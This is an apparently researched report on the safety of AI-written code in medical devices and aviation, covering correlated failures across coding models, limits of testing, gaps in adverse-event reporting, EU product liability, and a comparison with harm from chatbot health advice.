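1 − (1 − 0.00042)^200 ≈ 8%

so a program with this fault would pass the screening about 92% of the time. A tester who thought of trying three points in a line would have found it immediately.

Diversity among the programs reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined them in every possible group of three and took a majority vote on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups never failed. But if two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, the majority vote was wrong even though the third program was correct.

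*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 12 mostly older or smaller models on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. The programs' failures were most alike on extreme inputs, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

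That last result matters for companies that use one model in several roles, because telling a model to act as an independent tester changes the prompt but not the model. Using a different model as the tester is better. In the security tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models succeeded on 44% of tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. But all six failed on the other 56%, so a panel of them would still have missed a lot.

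### Why testing alone can't settle it

Nobody can test the most critical software enough to disregard how it was written. Aviation's usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is less than one in a billion flight hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing can't demonstrate rates that low for software.

The calculation is short. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the company needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

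e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the required failure-free test time T is about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running day and night would need 342 years. A single failure would invalidate the result, and any change to the software would in principle mean starting again. The test inputs would also have to match the aircraft's conditions in service, including the rare situations that cause most trouble.

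Testing can confirm more modest targets. Showing that a pump's software fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred pumps running at once could complete in about four months.

Testing several programs separately and multiplying their failure rates is valid only if their failures are independent, and the experiments with both people and coding agents found that they aren't. Suppose an aircraft follows the majority of three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour would be about 3 in 10 billion, which meets the target, and a company could test each program in a reasonable time.

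This is why standards also rely on process evidence: plans, reviews, links between requirements and tests, and checks by a second person. Nobody can convert this evidence into a failure rate. People trust it largely because human teams have worked this way for decades and airborne software has a good safety record. Code written by AI agents has no such record yet, even if a company produces all the same documents.

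### Should the rules take account of the author?

There is a good case for keeping general software standards author-neutral, so that they make the same demands of code whether a person or an AI wrote it. A test that exposes a missing pair of brackets works on anyone's code. The studies of real projects give no reason to think that agents introduce more ordinary bugs than people do. Rules about particular AI tools would also go out of date quickly, whereas author-neutral rules from 2006 and 2011 still apply to tools that didn't exist then.

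Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, adds that people never set a very high standard. Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, announced in July 2026 that he had stopped reading the code his agents wrote and relied on tests and other constraints instead. (Martin has since backed away from part of this approach.) Seemann, a programmer and author, was alarmed at first, but then reminded himself that "looking at the code was never foolproof". He sees no barrier in principle to a process in which no human reads the code, provided it produces fewer defects than the human process it replaces. He doesn't think any process has met that condition yet.

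The case against relying on the rules for AI-written code is that they depend on unstated assumptions about human authors, including the kinds of mistakes people make. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found clear differences between the defects in human and AI-written Python, although it tested older models. Review checklists are based on experience with human mistakes, so they may include many faults that models rarely make and too few that they make often. Human mistakes also vary between companies. If two rival pump makers use the same model, both pumps could contain the same fault, and no standard for a single product would detect that.

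Writing code faster can also weaken review. The standards don't limit how much code a reviewer may approve in a day, because the time it took to write code used to limit it. In an invented example, a team makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 90% of the faults, so two get through. If an agent doubles the number of changes at the same fault rate, and the hurried reviewers catch only 80%, eight get through. The customer-support company shows how this pressure on reviewers arises.

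A reviewer can also ask a human programmer to explain the code. If the question is why an empty weight field becomes 70 kg, the programmer may remember adding the figure to stop a crash and meaning to remove it. A model will produce a fluent explanation that may have nothing to do with how the line got there. This advantage of human authors is limited, because programmers forget and change jobs, and an agent's session record, if the company keeps it, can preserve more about how the code developed than any programmer would remember.

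On balance, using the same checks regardless of who or what wrote the code works well for checks on the code itself, such as tests that engineers derive from the requirements. It works much less well for checks whose value depends on who does them. For example, review by a second person is worth much less if both people rely on the same model.

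## Would anyone know if AI-written code had harmed someone?

Probably no one would know that AI-written code had caused the harm. If a fault in such code injured a patient, the manufacturer might well find the fault and recall the product, but the public record would be unlikely to show that a model had written the code. Reporting forms for medical devices and aircraft have places to record what failed and why, but none seems to have a place to record who or what wrote the software.

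### From the bedside to the recall database

Suppose the infusion pump from the earlier example is running in an American hospital. It reads a patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and more than doubles the dose. The patient's blood pressure rises and he has a stroke. A nurse stops the pump, and the hospital reports the injury to the manufacturer.

The nurse can describe the drug, the patient's condition and the rate on the display, but not whether a person or an AI wrote the code that calculates the rate. According to FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*, the hospital's part of the form needs four kinds of reporting code: one each for the device problem, the component involved, the patient's symptoms and the effect on the patient's health.

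Only the manufacturer is likely to learn that a model was involved. Its engineers can read the pump's event log, notice the weight of 154 and trace the overdose to the missing conversion. The project's version history might show that a coding agent wrote that function, or it might show only the name of the engineer who accepted it. Even an engineer who sees the agent's name has no particular reason to mention it in her report, because the repair is the same whoever wrote the code.

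The investigation might not get that far. If the pump's manual requires weights in kilograms, the manufacturer could blame the hospital for sending pounds. The official codes for such conclusions include "Failure to Follow Instructions", and the record would then contain no software fault.

If the manufacturer does blame its software, it reports the event to the FDA using seven kinds of code, including codes for its findings and for its conclusion about the root cause. The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose guide to choosing them includes an example of a failure of AI inside a product (IMDRF, 2026). A program that screens chest X-rays missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with lung disease because its training data included too few similar patients. The patient ended up in intensive care. The table compares the codes for that case with the ones the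 pump would probably get. The pump's conclusion code comes from PMDA's *Annex D 日本語訳*, the Japanese regulator's translation of the list.

| Kind of code | X-ray program that contains AI | Pump with AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | False negative result | Too much drug delivered |
| Component | Computer software | Computer software |
| Finding | Problem with AI training or validation (C1010) | Software problem |
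| Conclusion | Cause traced to AI training or validation (D19) | Inadequate software design (D0108) |

A search for D19 should return the X-ray case alongside other failures of trained models, but a search for D0108 would return the pump case mixed in with human programmers' design faults. The pump's manufacturer could mention the coding agent in the free text of its report, but nothing prompts it to.

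When the manufacturer recalls the pump, the FDA assigns a cause from a list of about 40, several of which concern software. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded* counted 58,374 recalls from 2002 to June 2026 and found that the FDA had attributed 5.9% to software design, the cause it would also assign to the pump's recall.

Recall notices describe what went wrong with a product, not how the company made its software. *Automated Impella Controller recall (Abiomed, Nov 2026)* (2026), Recall Atlas' copy of an FDA notice, reports that some units of Abiomed's heart-pump controller needed hardware, firmware or software updates. Nothing suggests that AI wrote any of that firmware, but the notice could have read the same if it had.

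### Could regulators add a code?

Anyone can propose a change to the codes. According to IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology*, the cut-off for each March release is the previous 1 September, so a proposal made now could not take effect before March 2028. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the forum received 380 requests in the latest round and made 128 changes. Only five of the changes were to the list of conclusions.

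The forum would have a reason to refuse a separate term for faults in AI-written code. It deliberately keeps the conclusions broad, and in its guide it rejects separate terms for every stage of design or type of manufacturing process. Manufacturers can add more detailed codes for their own use, so a pump maker could start marking such faults now, but regulators would not see those marks.

A conclusion code may be the wrong place to record whether AI wrote the software. The pump overdosed the patient because its software didn't convert pounds, and that would be the cause whoever wrote the software. A separate question with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown" would work better, and would also show how often manufacturers don't know.

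### Reports in Europe and in aviation

The EU requires IMDRF problem codes in reports of serious incidents, and Britain's device regulator uses the same terminology, according to Casus Consulting (2026). Reports there are likely to have much the same gap. English hospital staff also record incidents in a national NHS service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, but they know no more about a pump's source code than the American nurse does. A question about authorship would be more useful when the hospital built the faulty tool itself, since the person who prompted the agent may work there.

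In American aviation, 14 CFR 21.3 requires companies that hold design approvals to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists 13 kinds of event, such as the complete loss of more than one hydraulic system. Ground spoilers that rose in flight would presumably count as a flight control malfunction. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* explains whom to notify, when, and what to include. The rule calls for reports to identify the product, the system involved and the nature of the failure. A company could add that an AI model wrote the spoiler code, but the rule doesn't require it to.

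According to a training sheet from ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, companies need not report failures that they attribute to improper maintenance or use. As with the pump, a company that blames the user may keep a software fault out of the data. The rule also exempts failures already reported to the National Transportation Safety Board as accidents. That exemption matters less, because the board's investigators can spend a year or more on a crash and would probably ask how the company developed any software they suspected.

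### Databases that start with an AI system

Several organizations now collect reports of harm from AI. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news stories. Someone has to recognize that AI was involved before a case can be included. That is easy when a chatbot gives bad advice, but nobody at the bedside would think of the pump overdose as an AI incident.

The EU's AI Act has the same starting point. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, although it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The pump's conventional rate calculation is not an AI system, so an overdose it caused would fall under the ordinary device rules.

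### No confirmed case, and why that proves little

No injury to a patient or passenger appears to have been publicly traced to AI-written code. Such a case would most likely surface in news reports, because nobody can search the official databases for one.

Companies do trace other kinds of failure to AI-written code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report which suggests that four in five organizations have had outages because of such code. An outage is much easier to trace than an overdose because it often begins soon after the release that caused it. The pump's fault might have no effect for two years, until a hospital sends the pump a weight in pounds.

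For an injury to become a known case, several things have to happen in turn. The following probabilities are invented, but they show how quickly cases could disappear:

- Someone suspects the device and not the patient's illness: 50%.
- Someone reports it: 50%.
- The manufacturer finds the fault in the code: 60%.
- The manufacturer knows that a model wrote that code: 30%.
- The manufacturer or someone else makes this public: 10%.

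Multiplied together, these give 0.45%. If AI-written code had injured 100 people in unrelated incidents, the chance that the public would know of none of them is

(1 − 0.0045)^100 ≈ 64%

If AI-written code had injured nobody, the chance of silence would be 100%. Silence is therefore only slightly more likely with no injuries than with 100. With more optimistic figures, silence would be stronger evidence that nobody had been injured, and it would be strong evidence if the last two steps were close to certain.

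The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. It is fairly good evidence that AI-written code has not brought down an airliner, because investigators would have examined the wreckage, the flight data and probably the software. It is very weak evidence that such code has never led to a slightly wrong dose for a patient who was already dying. The lack of reports is also not evidence that hidden injuries exist.

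### How much data would settle it

Even with perfect reporting, single cases would not show whether AI-written code is more dangerous than human-written code, because that requires comparing rates. Suppose 0.5% of the medical-device modules that people write have a hazardous defect, compared with 1% of those that models write, where a module is a small piece of a program, such as the function that calculates the flow rate.

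A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The standard formula for the number of modules in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two defect rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With the rates above,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

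The researcher would need about 4,700 modules written by people and 4,700 written by models, and could expect to find about 23 defective modules in one group and 47 in the other. If a typical device had 100 modules, each group would equal the code in 47 devices. Few manufacturers have that many devices, but a regulator could pool data from several.

This is the best case, because it assumes that the researcher knows who or what wrote every module and that somebody has found every defect. If a fifth of the modules in each group had the wrong label, the apparent rates would move closer together, to 0.6% and 0.9%, and the researcher would need about 13,000 modules in each group. If the labels were right but only a tenth of the hazardous defects had been found, the researcher would need about 47,000. Modules in the same device also tend to share faults, so the researcher would need even more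 in either case. AI could double the rate of hazardous defects in medical software without anyone being able to tell from the reports for years.

### Does the author matter once the fault is known?

An accident investigator could reasonably object that none of this helps the patient. She needs to find the missing conversion, repair it and warn other hospitals, and those jobs are the same whether an engineer or a language model left it out. Focusing too much on AI could also distract her from the fact that the requirement never mentioned pounds.

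She is mostly right about a single accident, but preventing the next one depends on knowing which ways of working produce more faults. Device makers already accept this for physical goods. IMDRF's guide describes a case in which blood collection tubes spoiled samples. The manufacturer tested unused tubes from the same lot and traced the problem to the wrong mix of chemicals in production. The lot number connected the bad tubes with others made in the same way. A software version number identifies every pump with the faulty program, but nothing connects the faulty function with functions the same model wrote for the company's ventilators.

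Comparing defect rates by how the code was written could also show that AI-written code is no more dangerous than human-written code. If models introduced fewer hazardous defects than people, a manufacturer that banned AI-written code would be making its products less safe. The comparison would have to account for the easier tasks that agents tend to get.

### What an authorship record would hold

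To be useful after an injury, an authorship record needs more than a label that says "AI". For the pump's rate calculation it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it would tell an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Rate calculation, added in version 4.2 | When the fault entered the software |
| The author | Name and exact version of the model | Where else to look for similar faults |
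| The instructions | The engineer's prompt and the agent's session log | Whether the agent ignored the unit or nobody mentioned it |
| Human edits | An engineer rewrote the rounding | Which parts a person had worked on |
| The review | One engineer read every line | Whether a person could have caught the fault |
| The tests | Written by the same model | Whether code and tests might share a mistake |

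No one seems to have published figures on what it costs to keep such a record. A coding agent can fill in most of it. If a team made 1,000 changes a year and an engineer spent two minutes completing the entry for each one, that would take about 33 hours a year. Session logs would also need secure storage, since they can contain trade secrets. The part of each entry about review is the hardest to trust, because an engineer who skimmed the code can still write that she read every line.

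Authorship becomes harder to trace once people edit the code. Suppose an agent writes 20 lines for the rate calculation and an engineer rewrites three of them. A month later, a different model reformats the whole file. The version history may list the second model as the last author of all 20 lines, although it made none of the decisions about dosing. Someone who reads a chatbot's suggestion and then types the function by hand leaves no trace of AI.

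A percentage of AI-written lines would therefore mean very little. It makes more sense to record each change as it happens and put it into one of a few broad groups, such as "written by a person", "written by a model and edited by a person" and "written by a model and accepted unchanged". Some changes will be misclassified, and the sample-size figures show that such errors greatly increase the number of modules needed. But 13,000 modules with rough labels would still be more useful than any number of unlabelled ones.

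### Product liability in the EU

Companies might keep these records voluntarily if doing so helped them in court. The EU's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May from the original "after 9 December". Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

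The new European Union directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. The pump maker would have to compensate the patient whether an engineer or a model wrote the calculation. It could not easily use the directive to recover that money from the model's developer. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable, but the directive's preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product, and the model is not part of the pump. A contract between the two companies might give the pump maker a claim, and an authorship record would help to prove it.

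Under the directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the pump was defective unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that nobody yet knows whether a minor lapse in disclosure will trigger this presumption or whether key information has to be missing. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. Freshfields, another law firm, thinks the presumptions could in practice reverse the burden of proof. Both firms advise companies, so they have reason to emphasize the legal risks.

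These rules reward a manufacturer that can produce its evidence quickly, but they don't require it to create an authorship record. A court can order a company to compile new documents, but only from information the company already holds. A cautious lawyer might advise against keeping the record, because a patient's lawyer could use an entry showing that a reviewer approved the calculation in 40 seconds. That entry would add little to a claim under the directive, where the missing conversion is enough, but it could be damaging in a negligence claim, which the directive leaves to national law.

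The directive gives a pump maker a strong reason to avoid faults and keep its test results, but almost no reason to record who wrote the code. Regulators could change that fairly easily. Courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the preamble extends this presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. If device law required authorship records for software that can kill, a patient's lawyer could at least argue that courts should also presume a defect when those records are missing.

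Such records would have to be kept for as long as patients can bring claims, which is generally 10 years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. By then the supplier may have withdrawn the model, so nobody could run it again to see how it handled pounds.

The directive may also apply to hospitals that build their own tools. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its preamble counts products made for publicly funded services as commercial. An EU hospital whose in-house dose calculator injured a patient could therefore face the same liability as a device company, though it would probably have much worse records.

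Some European politicians want a separate law on liability for AI. The European Commission withdrew an earlier proposal, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. The Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Recent incidents with AI agents have driven much of the debate. A law written with those agents in mind could easily leave out a pump that contains no AI, even if AI wrote its code.

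## Does AI-written code do more harm than AI advice?

AI advice probably harms more people today, because hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health and usually nobody checks the answers before they act on them. AI-written code could do more harm in a single failure. Both judgments are tentative, since nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

The closest thing to a comparison is *Death by AI*, in which Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents involving AI and sorted them into five groups: robots (mostly self-driving cars), essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. There is no group for AI-written code, but such databases would probably miss a death it had caused. They do occasionally include less serious failures of AI-written code. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production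 Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) describes a system failure that led to a developer being fired, but mentions no injury.

### One formula for both

Without a published comparison, the best option is to build one and be open about the guesses in it. The same formula works for advice and code:

people harmed = uses × chance of error × share of errors not caught × harm per uncaught error

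All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose people have 1,000,000 medical consultations with chatbots. The chatbot is wrong in 2% of them, people fail to catch 10% of the errors, and 5% of the uncaught errors injure someone:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 100 people

For code, suppose models write 1,000 modules for medical devices, and 0.5% of the modules still have a hazardous defect after the manufacturers' reviews and tests. That leaves five defective modules. Devices run each module 10 million times, something triggers the defect once in 100,000 uses, and 20% of those failures injure a patient:

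- 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 defects
- 10,000,000 / 100,000 × 0.20 = 20 people per defect
- 5 × 20 = 100 people

The totals are equal by design, but one consultation in 10,000 harms someone, compared with one use of the code in 100 million. A patient would therefore be right to trust the device far more than the chatbot. The code still injures as many people because devices run it 10 billion times.

### The same average, very different luck

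Suppose one company's chatbot handles 100,000 of these consultations, and another company ships 100 of the modules. Each company should expect to injure 10 people.

If the chatbot's errors are independent, the first company has a 92% chance of injuring between 5 and 15 people and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of injuring nobody.

The device company's chance of having no defective module at all is

0.995^100 ≈ 61%

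so it will most likely injure nobody. It has a 30% chance of one defect, which would injure about 20 people, and a 9% chance of two or more. Of ten such companies, about six would have clean records and the other four would cause all the injuries. The six could honestly report that they had used coding agents for years without a problem, and they would be no more careful than the other four.

Harm from advice can also cluster, because a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question, although each reader still has a separate chance to doubt it. Device companies that use the same coding model may get the same defect, which would make the harm from code even more clustered than in the example.

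### Which guesses matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the harm. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones that could be wrong by the largest factor.

For code, that is how often something triggers the defect. A defect that shows up more often injures more people after release, but tests are also more likely to find it first. Suppose a manufacturer runs each module on 10,000 random inputs before release and fixes every failure it sees. This table follows a single defect that the coding agent has left in a module:

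| How often something triggers the defect | Chance that it survives testing | People injured if it survives | Average number injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 0.005% | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Once in 10,000 uses | 37% | 200 | 74 |
| Once in 100,000 uses | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Once in 1,000,000 uses | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| Once in 10,000,000 uses | 99.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a manufacturer tests a system over N uses, the most dangerous defects are those that appear about once in N uses. The tests have a fair chance of missing them, and they are still common enough to injure many people afterwards.

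The table also assumes that the device stays in use whatever happens. If the manufacturer withdrew each defective module after its third injury, the five defects in the original example would injure 15 people instead of 100. How quickly someone notices the defects therefore matters at least as much as how many there are.

The least certain input for advice is the share of errors that people catch. A nurse might well catch 90% of a chatbot's errors about a familiar drug, but if patients caught only half, the million consultations would injure 500 people.

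### What is known about advice

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare every week. By July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week were asking it health questions. Many of these questions, such as those about medical bills or preparing for an appointment, are unlikely to injure anyone.

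The error rate of AI health advice depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases developed by a panel of 29 physicians. Responses from widely used models had the potential to cause severe harm in 8.9% to 24.5% of cases. These figures are alarming, but a potentially harmful answer may never reach a patient who would act on it, and the cases are not a sample of what people ask at home.

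A dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, shows how fragile such figures can be. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published the first independent safety evaluation of the service in February. They tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

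Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from 64 variations of only four cases, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency. ChatGPT Health got 33 of the variations wrong. It also had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the four cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. When they could answer in their own words, the figure rose to 50%, but every one of those "errors" was advice to see a doctor the same day, which was scored as less urgent than going to an emergency department now.

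This criticism weakens the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. A patient with severe asthma who is told to wait for an afternoon appointment could still die. The study counts that advice as equivalent to "wait two days", so it can't provide a useful error rate for the formula.

There is better evidence on how well people catch errors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in scenarios that doctors wrote, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

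| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. Two users described a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

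The trial also suggests that people filter out very few of the models' bad suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final answers. An invented catch rate of 90% therefore looks far too high for the public. However, the participants weren't ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old. Current models may ask better questions, but no newer trial of this kind seems to exist.

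A chatbot's confidence doesn't help a user know when to doubt it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbot rated its confidence as high in all of them. Medical training helps, but not completely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made decisions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being told that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

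There are few documented injuries. In the clearest case, a 60-year-old man read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He became paranoid, began hallucinating and spent three weeks in hospital. According to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the normal maximum is 7.3. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none made the same mistake.

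Other cases are still allegations. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes a lawsuit in which a man says ChatGPT urged him to stay in his recliner in the hours before he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lungs by blood clots. He survived, and his doctors said lying still had probably made the embolism worse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers a suit in which a college student's family says ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom on the day he overdosed. Tuovinen found two deaths in which people suspected a chatbot had driven someone to suicide.

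### What conventional software has done

No injuries from AI-written code have been confirmed. Three well-known failures of conventional software show how much harm a single fault can do and how differently such faults arise. No public account attributes any of the three to AI-written code, and the first two happened before coding agents existed.

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that one fault depended on how fast the operator typed. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed a far stronger electron beam and a metal target in the beam's path. If the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software changed some settings but not others, and the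 machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way.

Banananomics' *How Software Killed Four People* describes one of the patients, Ray Cox, who had come to a Texas clinic for his ninth treatment. The operator saw only the message "Malfunction 54". She was used to harmless error messages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but it hurt nobody because separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings didn't match. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. A language model could easily make a timing error like this one, but people chose to remove the independent safeguard.

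Two **Boeing 737 MAX** aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The failure was chiefly in the requirements and safety assessment. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the requirements let MCAS act on only one. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds, but their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

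The code did what Boeing had specified. A coding agent given the same requirements would presumably have written something equally deadly, and so would a careful engineer. So there is a limit to what anyone can learn from asking who or what wrote the code, and a company that uses AI to draft requirements may be taking a bigger risk than one that uses it only to write code.

The CrowdStrike outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the update supplied 21 input fields to a program that expected 20. The program read past the end of its list, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checks had missed this coding error, and SecurityWeek lists the lack of a specific test among the causes.

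In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions on the day of the outage at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days because staff had to repair each computer by hand. Tully and colleagues did not count injuries, so their data don't show how many patients the outage harmed.

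The CrowdStrike program was security software, not a medical device, so a hospital could have bought only well-tested devices and still lost access to its scans. But staff knew within minutes that their computers had crashed and could switch to paper. The Therac-25, by contrast, appeared to work normally between accidents, which is largely why it stayed in use for a year and a half after the first overdose.

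All three cases are famous because the harm was unusually large, so they don't show how much harm the average defect causes. They do show that the formula's invented figure of 20 injuries per defect is well within the range of what has happened.

### Harm compared with what?

"Harm from AI-written code" could mean all the injuries the code causes, or only those that human programmers would have avoided. In the example, AI-written code would injure 100 patients, but if people also left hazardous defects in 0.5% of modules, going back to human programmers would prevent none of those injuries. If people left defects in 0.6% of modules, using AI would have prevented one defect and about 20 injuries. Studies of ordinary software projects have mostly not found that agents introduce more bugs than people do, so the extra harm could be small or even negative.

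Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues made many bad decisions with a chatbot, but the control group made about as many without one. This suggests that the older chatbots did little to improve or worsen people's choice of what to do. However, the control group was better at spotting the most serious conditions.

Some people have no good alternative to a chatbot. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that users in underserved rural communities send it nearly 600,000 health messages a week. If 1% of the million hypothetical consultations led someone to get care they would otherwise have put off, and 2% of those people avoided an injury, the chatbot would have spared 200 people an injury while injuring 100. Nobody has measured the real numbers. Even trials designed to show benefits often measure other outcomes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate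 primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist, and its main outcomes were the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and the ease of communication.

AI can also find defects in code, whoever wrote it. A model that found one in five of the hazardous defects in the example would prevent about 20 injuries. It is hard to say how much this happens in practice. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) concludes that AI fixes more security flaws than it introduces, but its score subtracts AI's share of the fixes from AI's share of the flaws introduced, so the positive scores it reports would mean the opposite. Either the definition or the conclusion must be wrong, so the result cannot be used as evidence for either side.

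### How many defects would match the harm from advice?

If 300 million people consult ChatGPT about their health every week, and one in 10 million of them is seriously injured each week by following a wrong answer, that would mean 30 serious injuries a week, or 1,560 a year. The injury rate is another invented figure, but it seems low given how often chatbots fail in tests.

At 20 injuries per defect, AI-written code would have to introduce 78 new hazardous defects a year to do as much harm as AI advice. If 0.5% of modules were defective, models would have to write 15,600 modules a year that can injure a patient and that devices run millions of times. That could happen eventually, but it probably hasn't yet, because manufacturers have only recently begun to use coding agents and a new device can take years to reach hospitals. This is the main reason to think advice does more harm at present.

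AI-written code could come to do more harm than AI advice, because code accumulates. When a supplier replaces a chatbot's model, the old model's mistakes mostly disappear with it, as the bromide advice seems to have done. A module that a coding agent writes today could still be running in an infusion pump in 15 years, along with everything that later agents add to it.

The answer also depends on which code one counts. In *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026), two medical physicists debate whether AI-written software for radiotherapy needs special checks. Yi Wang argues that it doesn't. He points out that studies of faults in AI-written code examine it before a device manufacturer has reviewed and tested it, so they reveal little about the faults that reach patients. He also sees no sign of more safety incidents since AI coding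 tools became common. Alon Witztum replies that nobody records which incidents involve AI-written code, and that Wang's argument assumes a manufacturer and a regulator are involved, which isn't the case when a physicist has a model write a script for her own clinic.

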